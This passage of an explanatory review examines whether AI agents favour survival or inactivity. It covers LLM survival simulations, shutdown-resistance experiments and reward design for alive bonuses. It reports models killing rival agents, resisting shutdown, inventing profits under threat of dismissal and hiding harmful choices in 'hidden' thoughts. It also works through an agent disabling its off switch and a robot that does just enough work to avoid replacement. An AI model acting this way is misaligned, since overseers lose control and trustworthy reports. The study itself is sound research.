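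The researchers conclude that models pick up a survival instinct from human writing. If so, the instinct is inconsistent. A general drive to survive should have affected both the starvation and poison tests, but Gemini 2.5 Pro killed the other agent in half of its starvation trials and walked into the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually failed to cross the poison, yet it gave energy away in 83% of its starvation trials.

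Obedience could also explain why agents stopped at the poison, since telling someone they will die if they step somewhere usually means they shouldn't step there. The warning also leaves unclear whether the agent would live long enough to reach the treasure, so an agent that cared only about the task might reasonably stop. A further test could keep the poison but tell the agent that the user accepts its loss. If the agent then crossed, it had probably stopped earlier out of obedience.

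Weak spatial reasoning explains some of GPT-4o-mini's failures. It completed only half of the safe trials and hesitated in them 9.3 times on average, almost as often as at the poison. But the other three models that fell to 33% completed the safe route every time, so they could find their way. Claude 3.5 Haiku is harder to explain because it rarely hesitated at the edge.

Spatial reasoning matters more when agents have to find food. Masumori and Ikegami compared a list of coordinates with a map drawn in text characters. Every model collected about a third to a half as much energy with the map as with the list. An agent that can't read its map may therefore be mistaken for one that avoids searching.

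A model may also be imitating stories about people in similar situations. To test the effect of framing, the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game." GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17%, which they suggest may be a sign that its earlier attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. However, the added sentence didn't change the rules about energy or death, so a stable drive to survive should have produced much the same behaviour. A model that continues whatever story it is given could easily act differently in a survival drama and a game. (With six trials each, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.)

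In the starvation test, an agent that killed its neighbour at once and then stayed put could last about 40 steps, compared with about 20 for one that only stayed put. Many pairs instead searched the empty grid together until they starved, using energy twice as fast as if they had waited. Searching was a reasonable gamble, since the agents could see only nearby squares and a single find would have more than doubled their reserves.

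The clearest case of inactivity came when food was plentiful. In a larger simulation with two rich feeding areas, GPT-4.1-mini agents became sedentary once they had ample energy and could no longer reproduce because the population had reached its limit of 60. Resting saved energy, and they had little left to use it for, much like the well-fed agents that Sokoloski and colleagues trained to pause. But GPT-4o agents kept exploring under the same conditions, so the setting alone didn't determine the behaviour.

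Some inactivity may come from agents repeating what they wrote earlier. Masumori and Ikegami let each agent write itself a note at every step and included its last three notes in the next prompt. In one example, an agent had 343 units of energy and several food sources nearby. It had written in all three notes, in nearly the same words, that it was continuing to observe its surroundings, and it then chose to stay. Language models tend to continue the pattern of the text in their prompt, so an agent that waits once and writes about it may be more likely to wait again.

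### When waiting uses up the reserve

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents used energy for every token they wrote (a token is a word or part of a word), and larger models used more per token. Five small models took part in each run, which lasted up to 30 rounds. In each round, an agent could attempt a quiz question, donate energy or idle. A correct answer gained the agent 200, 500 or 800 units, depending on the question's difficulty. Idling used a flat 10 units, plus the energy for the tokens the agent wrote while deciding to idle. An agent with no energy shut down until another agent donated some.

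The instructions gave survival as the agents' main motivation, so this experiment can't show whether they would have valued survival unprompted. Agents also had to maximise their own energy in the competitive version and the group's total energy in the cooperative version. The table gives the share of decisions in which each model idled, with its average number of active rounds in brackets. Each row covers five runs.

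| Condition | Gemma4-E4B | Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, competitive | 0% (30.0) | 1% (30.0) | 0% (30.0) | 10% (14.0) | 14% (5.2) |
| Standard, cooperative | 2% (23.8) | 0% (30.0) | 1% (28.8) | 9% (19.2) | 16% (10.4) |
| Equal token price, competitive | 2% (30.0) | 3% (30.0) | 1% (30.0) | 0% (30.0) | 0% (30.0) |
| Equal token price, cooperative | 3% (30.0) | 0% (30.0) | 1% (30.0) | 0% (30.0) | 1% (30.0) |
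| No discussion, competitive | 0% (30.0) | 1% (30.0) | 0% (30.0) | 0% (27.2) | 4% (15.6) |
| No discussion, cooperative | 0% (29.6) | 0% (30.0) | 0% (29.6) | 0% (30.0) | 5% (23.6) |
| No memory, competitive | 1% (29.4) | 0% (30.0) | 1% (30.0) | 2% (15.2) | 2% (12.6) |
| No memory, cooperative | 0% (25.2) | 0% (27.0) | 0% (27.6) | 0% (20.4) | 3% (15.4) |
| Half as many jobs, competitive | 2% (30.0) | 1% (30.0) | 0% (30.0) | 15% (9.2) | 0% (7.2) |
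| Half as many jobs, cooperative | 4% (23.8) | 3% (30.0) | 0% (30.0) | 18% (14.0) | 18% (9.8) |

The two largest models did most of the idling and shut down earliest, but idling didn't necessarily cause the early shutdowns. They used more energy than the small models and may have idled because they were running low, as the theory of low budgets would predict with many rounds left. When every model used the same energy per token, these two lasted all 30 rounds and almost never idled. The counts are also small, since the 14% for Qwen3.5-9B represents only about four decisions across five runs. To find out whether idling helps, researchers would have to make randomly chosen agents idle.

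An agent could not have survived long by idling. In the standard cooperative condition, Qwen3.5-4B used an average of 74 units per round deciding what to do, so an idle round would typically have used at least 84. The small models lasted by answering questions using few units. In the standard competitive condition, Gemma4-E4B earned 1.39 units for every unit it spent.

The cooperative goal made that model less careful about its own survival. It used 29% of its actions to donate energy, and nearly all the group's donations went to the two largest models. It shut down at least once in 40% of the cooperative runs and never in the competitive ones. A small change to the stated goal made an agent risk shutdown for others, which is easier to explain by obedience than by a fixed drive to survive.

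In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026), sixteen agents, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lived on a 9-by-9 grid and lost food every turn as upkeep, whatever they did. Resting restored health but saved no food. With the food supply held constant, resting rose from 1.9% of actions at an upkeep of 2 to 9.0% at an upkeep of 7. At the higher upkeep, 39% of actions were still gathering and 23% were moving.

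At upkeeps of 8 to 15, games lasted only 5 to 12 turns, and 56% to 68% of actions were moves. Pasichnyk describes this as a collapse of behaviour under extreme pressure, but these games also had only one or two food sources instead of eight, so agents had to travel further to eat. At an upkeep of 7, moves made up less than a quarter of actions with eight sources, and a game with two sources lasted 12 turns instead of 20. Most settings had only one run, so even the rise in resting may be due to chance.

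Low upkeep would be a better test of whether agents prefer inactivity, because agents need to eat less. Pasichnyk reports that agents under low pressure fell into loops of gathering and moving rather than resting. The prompt described their setting as a "survival arena", which may have led them to act as if they should stay busy.

Language-model agents outside a simulation can also use up resources by waiting. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six agents internet access, long-term memory and a budget, and counted an agent as dead when its budget ran out. The agents ran on newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. A language model uses no budget when it isn't running, but the software woke the first agent every five minutes. On some nights the agent woke dozens of times only to go back to sleep, which used up most of its daily budget. The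 researchers fixed the problem by lengthening the interval.

At first, the agents rarely started anything themselves. The software's default instructions told them not to pursue self-preservation and encouraged them to stay silent when idle. After Masumori and colleagues removed these instructions and told the agents that they were "artificial life", self-started activity rose steeply. The researchers made other changes during the same period, so they can't attribute the whole rise to the new wording. But the agents were probably passive at first at least partly because they were following the default instructions.

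More activity did not make the agents self-supporting. None earned enough to replace its initial $600, and the researchers eventually gave them an allowance of $15 a day. The first income an agent earned for itself was $5, from a book of essays sold on day 85. On a fixed budget with no income, an agent that mostly slept would have lasted longer.

### Tests that leave out the passive option

In many tests of self-preservation, a model must choose between shutdown and wrongdoing. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 such cases for *Survive at All Costs*. In each one, the model has a job and faces a threat such as a more efficient competitor. It can take either an ethical action that may lead to its shutdown or a harmful one that protects it, but it has no option to wait, ask a person or do nothing.

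Some models created a passive option by refusing to choose. GPT-oss-120B refused in 99.6% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 68%. Lu and colleagues count these refusals separately and call them a poor safety strategy, because an agent that refuses to work is not useful. A refusal might reflect caution, a rule learned in training or a dislike of the question, so it isn't evidence that a model tries to survive by being inactive.

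How the question was asked also had a large effect. Lu and colleagues asked each model for two thoughts, a public one for users and a hidden one to guide its actions. GPT-5-Chat made the harmful choice in 0.9% of its public thoughts and 92.7% of its hidden ones. They treat the gap as a sign of concealment, but asking for a hidden thought also encourages the model to write a character with something to hide.

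Their own follow-up gives that reading some support. When they asked for a single thought, Llama-3.1-8B made the harmful choice in 4.1% of cases, compared with 45.9% of its hidden thoughts. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 25.8% to 8.2%, but rose to 46.4% when they added a few sentences saying that the mission mattered most and that shutdown would make the model useless.

The two-option format can't fully explain these results, because Lu and colleagues found that models still proposed harmful actions at comparably high rates when the prompt listed no options. In another experiment, four models were told that repeated losses would lead to their dismissal, then asked to report a company's finances. All four reported accurately in profitable years, but each sometimes invented profits in years of loss. The threat was the same throughout, so the experiment can't separate its effect from a tendency to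 report good results. It does show that a threatened model may act when doing its job honestly would be more passive.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rates the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The evidence comes from two studies, both of which used artificial crises and primed the model with a goal. In one of them, harmful action was the only option that preserved the goal, so the model may have been solving the problem it was given. Uuk and colleagues add that role-play and instruction-following remain possible explanations, and that neither study looked for subtler forms of self-preservation, such as hiding abilities. Lying low to avoid attention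 would be another subtle form, and tests of acute crises can't detect it.

### Selection among prompts

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with actual selection. Each population had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new agent, whose instructions were reworded from those of one of the five most profitable survivors.

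One market charged agents 1 unit per token and had no penalty for wrong answers. Over ten runs, average token use fell from 309 to 160 per problem, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Selection favoured instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word". The other market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer but charged nothing for tokens. Accuracy there rose from 37% to 94%, and token use also rose.

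The agents didn't know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so they can't have planned any of this. When Pilgrim and colleagues instead removed and copied agents at random, accuracy and token use tended to rise, so the rewording alone doesn't explain the fall in the market that charged for tokens.

Selection favored agents that did less of the useful work, because using fewer tokens let them survive much longer. An agent using 309 tokens per problem would lose 209 units a round and go bankrupt in round 5, while one using 160 would lose 60 a round and last until round 17.

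The agents never became fully inactive, though, and every agent submitted an answer in every round. An agent that wrote ten tokens and submitted nothing would have lost only 10 units a round and lasted all 25 rounds, longer than the average agent. But it would have made no profit, and the researchers copied the most profitable agents rather than the longest-lived. An agent that submitted an answer in fewer than 100 tokens would have made money and never gone bankrupt. All the instructions also descended from one prompt that told the agent to submit an answer, so a completely silent agent may never have arisen.

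This selects for profit as well as survival, and it changed only the prompts. No published experiment seems to have trained a language model itself on survival time or length of run. *GlyphBench* (2026) would suit such an experiment. It provides 303 standard tasks for training language models by reinforcement learning, including survival games, with episodes capped at 512 steps and total rewards between −1 and 1. Researchers could train one copy of a model with a small alive bonus and another without it, then compare how often each waits when it could safely act. The second copy is essential because the model may tend to wait even without survival training.

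## Changing the objective so that inactivity no longer wins

A designer who doesn't want an inactive agent can add hunger or rivals to the environment, but changing the reward is usually easier. The simplest change is to raise or lower the points the agent gets at every step. This has an effect only if the agent can influence how long its run lasts.

### What a constant reward does

Suppose a run lasts N steps and the designer adds a constant c to the reward at each step. Without discounting, the new total is

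(r₁ + c) + (r₂ + c) + … + (r_N + c) = old total + cN

Adding a constant c to the reward at each step adds cN to the total reward of a run of N steps. If every run has the same length, every policy gains the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. If the agent's actions affect N, a positive c rewards survival and a negative c punishes it. With a discount factor g, the added amount is c(1 − g^N)/(1 − g), whose size also grows with N.

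*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) describes an agent that loses a point at every step until it reaches a goal, so its best policy is to take the shortest route there. If the agent instead gained a point at every step, its best policy would be to avoid the goal.

The constant matters only because an agent gets nothing after termination. If Humanoid kept giving the agent 5 points per step after a fall, up to step 1,000, the alive bonus would no longer favour standing.

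A constant can also enter a reward unnoticed. Some programs learn a reward from people's choices between pairs of short clips of equal length. Adding a constant to the reward at every step raises the score of both clips equally, so the choices don't reveal its value. The learned reward may then favour endless survival or immediate termination by chance. Knox and colleagues report that this caused dramatic problems in their own experiments. One solution, described in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), is to treat every finished run as continuing for ever with zero reward. A clip that extends past the end then contains fewer steps that earn the constant, so people's choices reveal it.

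### Ending the run early

Penalizing the agent for every step discourages standing still, but it can also lead the agent to end the run early. Suppose reaching a goal earns 10 points, the goal is 20 steps away, and each step subtracts 1 point. Going to the goal scores 10 − 20 = −10. An agent that can end the run at once, for example by falling over, scores −1.

The table shows how the scores change with the reward per step, under a cap of 1,000 steps.

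| Reward per step | End the run at once | Go straight to the goal | Stay put until the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −10 | −1,000 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | 8 | −100 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 12 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 1,000 |

Going to the goal scores higher than quitting as long as the penalty per step is below 10/19, or about 0.53 points. An agent early in training that needs 200 steps to find the goal would score higher by quitting at any penalty above about 0.05, so it may learn to quit before it learns the short route.

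Any positive reward per step, by contrast, makes delay worthwhile. An agent that knows how many steps have passed could wait for 980 steps and then walk to the goal, collecting both rewards. With discounting, a small positive reward need not encourage delay, because a delayed goal is worth less. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no cap, going straight to the goal remains best up to a reward of about 0.1 per step.

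*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) describes agents that were given an extra "fear" signal to keep them away from dangerous states. One version of the signal was slightly negative at every step, so it accidentally penalized staying alive and made it optimal to end the game.

A designer who wants speed can avoid this by rewarding it only in successful runs. *InftyThink+* (2026) trains language models to solve problems in fewer rounds of reasoning, but a wrong answer earns nothing, however quickly the model gives it. But a model that never succeeds gets no guidance from this kind of reward.

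*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives a way to check a reward before training. The method is to calculate the scores for idling, crashing and completing a drive, then find the crash rate at which driving and idling score the same. For one published reward, that rate was one crash per 0.11 kilometres. Under that reward, a car that crashed slightly less often than once every 110 metres would score better by driving than by idling, which the designers would not have wanted.

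### Why the sign of the reward matters

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a general version of these results for an ideal agent that knows exactly how its environment works. They define death as the point after which the agent observes nothing and takes no more actions. For an agent that maximises reward, death is equivalent to entering a permanent state in which the reward is always zero.

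If rewards are never negative and some other action has a positive value, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Changing the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore turns an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it. The theorem covers only certain, immediate death, so an agent with positive rewards may still take a risk if the reward is large enough, like the robot that left its shelter for three extra points per step.

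Martin and colleagues also considered an ideal agent that has to learn how dangerous its environment is. The agent can't learn from its own death, so each time it survives a risk, it becomes more confident that the environment is safe. But it gains no such confidence about actions it never tries, so an agent that has always stayed put could go on believing that moving is deadly.

They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough, though they acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a safety risk. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that the agent would try to shut down immediately if it could. It would therefore do no useful work if it had access to an off switch.

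### Removing the bonus or paying for progress

The remedies below change different parts of the problem, and each can fail in its own way.

| Remedy | What it changes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the alive bonus | Standing still earns nothing | A beginner may never learn to stay up |
| Paying only for progress | The agent earns points only by getting closer to the goal | It may lunge and fall |
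| Potential-based shaping | The agent gets earlier feedback | If inactivity was the best policy, it still is |
| Handling time limits correctly | The agent knows the deadline, or learns to look past it | The alive bonus still favours standing |
| Learning a reward for the end of a run | Ending a run can be good or bad, depending on the task | It needs suitable demonstrations |
| Rewarding time at a goal | Lasting pays only after arrival | The agent has to find the goal first |

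Subtracting the alive bonus from the reward worked for Mania and colleagues' Humanoid, but in *Learning to Locomote* a walker trained without the bonus just fell forward. A constant positive reward also discourages an agent from ending the episode early, which is one reason *HuMBLE* includes one.

Rewarding progress means giving the agent points for each step towards the goal and subtracting the same number for each step back. The total then depends only on how much closer the agent has come, so standing still and walking in circles both earn nothing. If the designer forgets to subtract points for steps back, the agent can earn points indefinitely by going back and forth. Even with the subtraction, a robot that lunges forward one metre and falls still earns points for that metre.

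*ProCredit* (2026), which rewards language-model agents for progress, shows that discounting adds a "length tax". Suppose a task has three stages, each worth a third of a point. With a discount factor of 0.95, finishing a stage every two turns is worth 0.86 points at the start, while finishing one every four turns is worth 0.71. In the experiments, discounting shortened the agents' runs at all three levels of difficulty. This helps prevent dawdling but is less useful for a task that should take a long time.

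### Shaping without changing the best policy

Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, gives an agent guidance without changing which policy is best. The designer assigns each state a number called its potential, Φ, which might be higher closer to the goal. Each move then earns an extra reward of

gΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

When the agent adds up these rewards with discounting, the potentials of all the states along the way cancel. What remains is

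g^N Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that the first term can change the best policy when runs end in states with different potentials. The solution is to set the potential to zero at the last step, however long the run, so that every policy gets the same total from shaping. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) credits this solution to Grześ.

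For example, suppose an agent receives an alive bonus of 5 points per step and the discount factor is 0.99. A potential of −500 in every state produces the same bonus, since 0.99 × (−500) + 500 = 5. But with this correction, the agent also receives 500 points at termination, which equals the discounted total of the bonus if it continued forever. An agent that falls at once and one that never falls both get a discounted total of 500, so the bonus no longer rewards survival.

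Shaping can therefore help an agent stuck at a local optimum by rewarding its first useful movements, but it can't help if inactivity is the best policy under the original reward.

### Deadlines and interruptions

Some agents stay inactive because they can't tell how much time is left. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that can stay where it is for no reward or jump into a trap. The jump earns 1 point, but the agent loses 1 point for every later step in the trap. The best policy is to jump on the last step. In a long episode, an agent that has no clock and always makes the same choice does best by never jumping.

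In another example, a car is nine places from an exit, behind a slow queue. At each step, waiting in the queue has a 50% chance of moving it forward one place. Overtaking has an 80% chance but carries a 10% risk of a crash that ends the run. With plenty of time, the car can reach the exit safely by waiting. With only nine steps left, waiting succeeds 0.2% of the time and overtaking 13%. An agent given the time remaining learned to adjust its risks accordingly.

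Pardo and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated hopper. Without a clock or discounting, it learned to stay in place and collect the alive bonus. When given a clock, it hopped forward and threw itself ahead just before the time limit to gain extra distance.

That leap is a problem if the robot is supposed to keep going after training. For open-ended tasks, Pardo and colleagues make the learning algorithm add its estimate of the rewards that would have followed the time limit. Trained this way in runs of only 200 steps, the hopper learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. But the estimate also includes future alive bonuses, so it doesn't make standing any less rewarding for a robot that already stands safely.

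Treating an interruption as a termination can create a survival objective by itself. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a run ended when a human expert pressed an emergency stop. Interventions carried zero reward, but the policy still learned to avoid them "at all costs", and its success rate collapsed. Treating the stop as a truncation solved the problem, because the algorithm then still counted the value of the next state.

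### Learning how good it is to stop

An agent that learns by imitation can acquire a survival objective from its reward formula. In adversarial imitation learning, a neural network called a discriminator estimates the probability D that a move came from an expert's demonstration rather than from the learner. The learner earns more for moves that look like the expert's.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that two common reward formulas have opposite biases. −log(1 − D) is never negative, so it encourages long runs, while log D is never positive, so it encourages the learner to end the run early.

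In the paper's example, an expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while a learner goes back to state 1 once before finishing. A fully trained discriminator gives 0.69 points for moving from state 1 to state 2, 1.10 for reaching the goal and nothing for going back. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route scores 1.78 and the learner's scores 2.44, because the learner is rewarded twice for the first move.

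Kostrikov and colleagues fixed D at 0.5 to see how much the formula alone could achieve. This made the reward a constant 0.69 per step, with no information about the expert. A simulated hopper still scored about 1,000 points, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than an agent that directly copied the demonstrations. A good score on such a task may therefore come more from the survival bonus than from imitation.

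The same formula failed completely with a robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible, even with 600 human demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues corrected the bias by having the discriminator also score the state after a run ends. Ending a run then earns a reward if experts end theirs by reaching the goal, while falling over is treated as a beginner's mistake if only beginners do it. With this correction, the arm quickly learned the task. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes the practical drawback that programmers have to add the extra end states to every environment.

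### Survival Reinforcement Learning

Another option is to reward survival only at the goal. If the agent in the earlier example earned 1 point for each step there and nothing elsewhere, going straight to the goal would score about 980 under a cap of 1,000 steps. Staying put and quitting would both score zero.

*Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea, but there "survival" means not having reached the goal yet, and the agent tries to keep that period short. A neural network estimates the hazard of arrival, which is the probability of reaching the goal at each future step, given that the agent hasn't reached it before. Multiplying the probabilities of not arriving at each step gives the probability that the agent is still on its way after any number of steps, and the agent learns to make those probabilities small. Runs that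 never reach the goal also help the network learn, because they show that the journey takes longer than the run lasted.

An earlier version counted only the first moment of arrival. With a 32-layer network, a simulated humanoid reached its target every time, but it lunged at full speed and fell, so it spent almost no time there. A robot arm hit a cube so hard that it slid past the target. The new version counts an arrival only after the agent has met the goal for k steps in a row. With k at 32, the humanoid slowed down as it approached and spent nearly 600 of 1,000 steps at the target. The arm needed a k of 20 to hold the cube in position.

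Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the time spent at the goal:

average time at goal ≥ (1 − p)(H − average arrival time)

H is the length of the run, and p is the highest probability, at any step after arrival, of being away from the goal. An agent that arrives after 200 of 1,000 steps and is away at most a quarter of the time after that spends at least 600 steps at the goal. In a test with a 16-layer network, raising k from 1 to 32 lowered the humanoid's p from about 1 to 0.43.

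The method clearly beat the leading alternative, contrastive reinforcement learning, in 7 of 12 environments, using half as many layers. In a maze four times the usual size, it succeeded more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 30% for the alternative. It did worse on a hard pushing task, because the arm rarely touched the cube during exploration and so had little chance to reach the goal and be rewarded for time spent there.

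Every experimental run lasted 1,000 steps, so the agents couldn't gain by surviving longer or ending a run early. The researchers didn't compare the method with an alive bonus, so the results don't show how well it would work on a robot that had already learned to stand still. A follow-up, *ChronoSRL* (2026), directly predicts the time spent near the goal.

### Is a passive agent a safe one?

A designer who leaves an inactive agent alone because it seems harmless is assuming that inactivity does little harm and that the agent will stay inactive even when something threatens to end its run.

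Avoidable threats undermine the assumption about staying inactive. Suppose an agent rests in a safe place, but its owner has a 1% chance of switching it off at each step. It could spend one step trying to disable the switch. If it fails, the owner switches it off at once, and if it succeeds, nothing can end its run. With a cap of 1,000 steps, resting gives an average lifetime of about 100 steps. Trying gives

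1 + 999 × (chance of success)

The attempt is worthwhile even if it fails almost 90% of the time. The agent would then go back to resting, so it would be active for only one step in a thousand. Like the agent that mended its roof, it acts because acting removes a danger.

A short planning horizon makes the agent safer. With a discount factor of 0.9, it should leave the switch alone if the attempt has more than about a 9% chance of failing. An agent also has to know about the switch and be able to reach it, and a standing Humanoid meets neither condition.

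Training an agent to have little effect on the world may not solve this. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve various other goals, compared with doing nothing. Suppose one of those goals is to stay switched on, worth 1 point per step, and the agent has two chances to disable its off switch. With a discount factor of 0.99, disabling it at the first chance makes that goal worth 100 points. Doing nothing leaves it worth 99, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore 1 point. It would be 100 if the method compared where the two choices eventually lead, with the agent on in one case and off in the other.

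In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that AI agents in general will resist shutdown. He discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 language models learned, partway through a set of maths problems, that they were about to be shut down. The three most capable models resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to comply reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models with clearer instructions. The models had an unfinished task, so the results may reflect confusion about what the user wanted.

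Thorstad also argues that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be harmful, so an agent that cares about people has a reason to comply. This doesn't apply to an agent that values only its own survival, for which the request is just a sign that the hazard has gone up.

Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues removed agents' preference for longer runs. They trained agents in small grid worlds to choose at random between possible run lengths and to collect as many coins as they could in whichever length they chose. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly. Thorstad objects that such agents give up useful work. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long one 100, the agent averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent would take the long run every time. The number of lost coins has no upper limit, but with two possible lengths the agent's average is always at least half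 of the best score.

Inactivity can do serious harm when people rely on the agent. Suppose a robot inspects bridges, and 2% of its inspections would reveal a crack that costs $1 million if nobody finds it. Going out carries a 1% risk of a $10,000 accident. Each skipped inspection then costs $20,000 on average, while accidents cost an average of $100 per trip. If the owner knows that the robot never leaves its shed, someone else can inspect the bridge, so the danger is greater when the robot appears to be working.

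An owner who notices the neglect will probably replace the robot. A robot that could predict this, and whose only objective was to last, would do just enough work to avoid being replaced.
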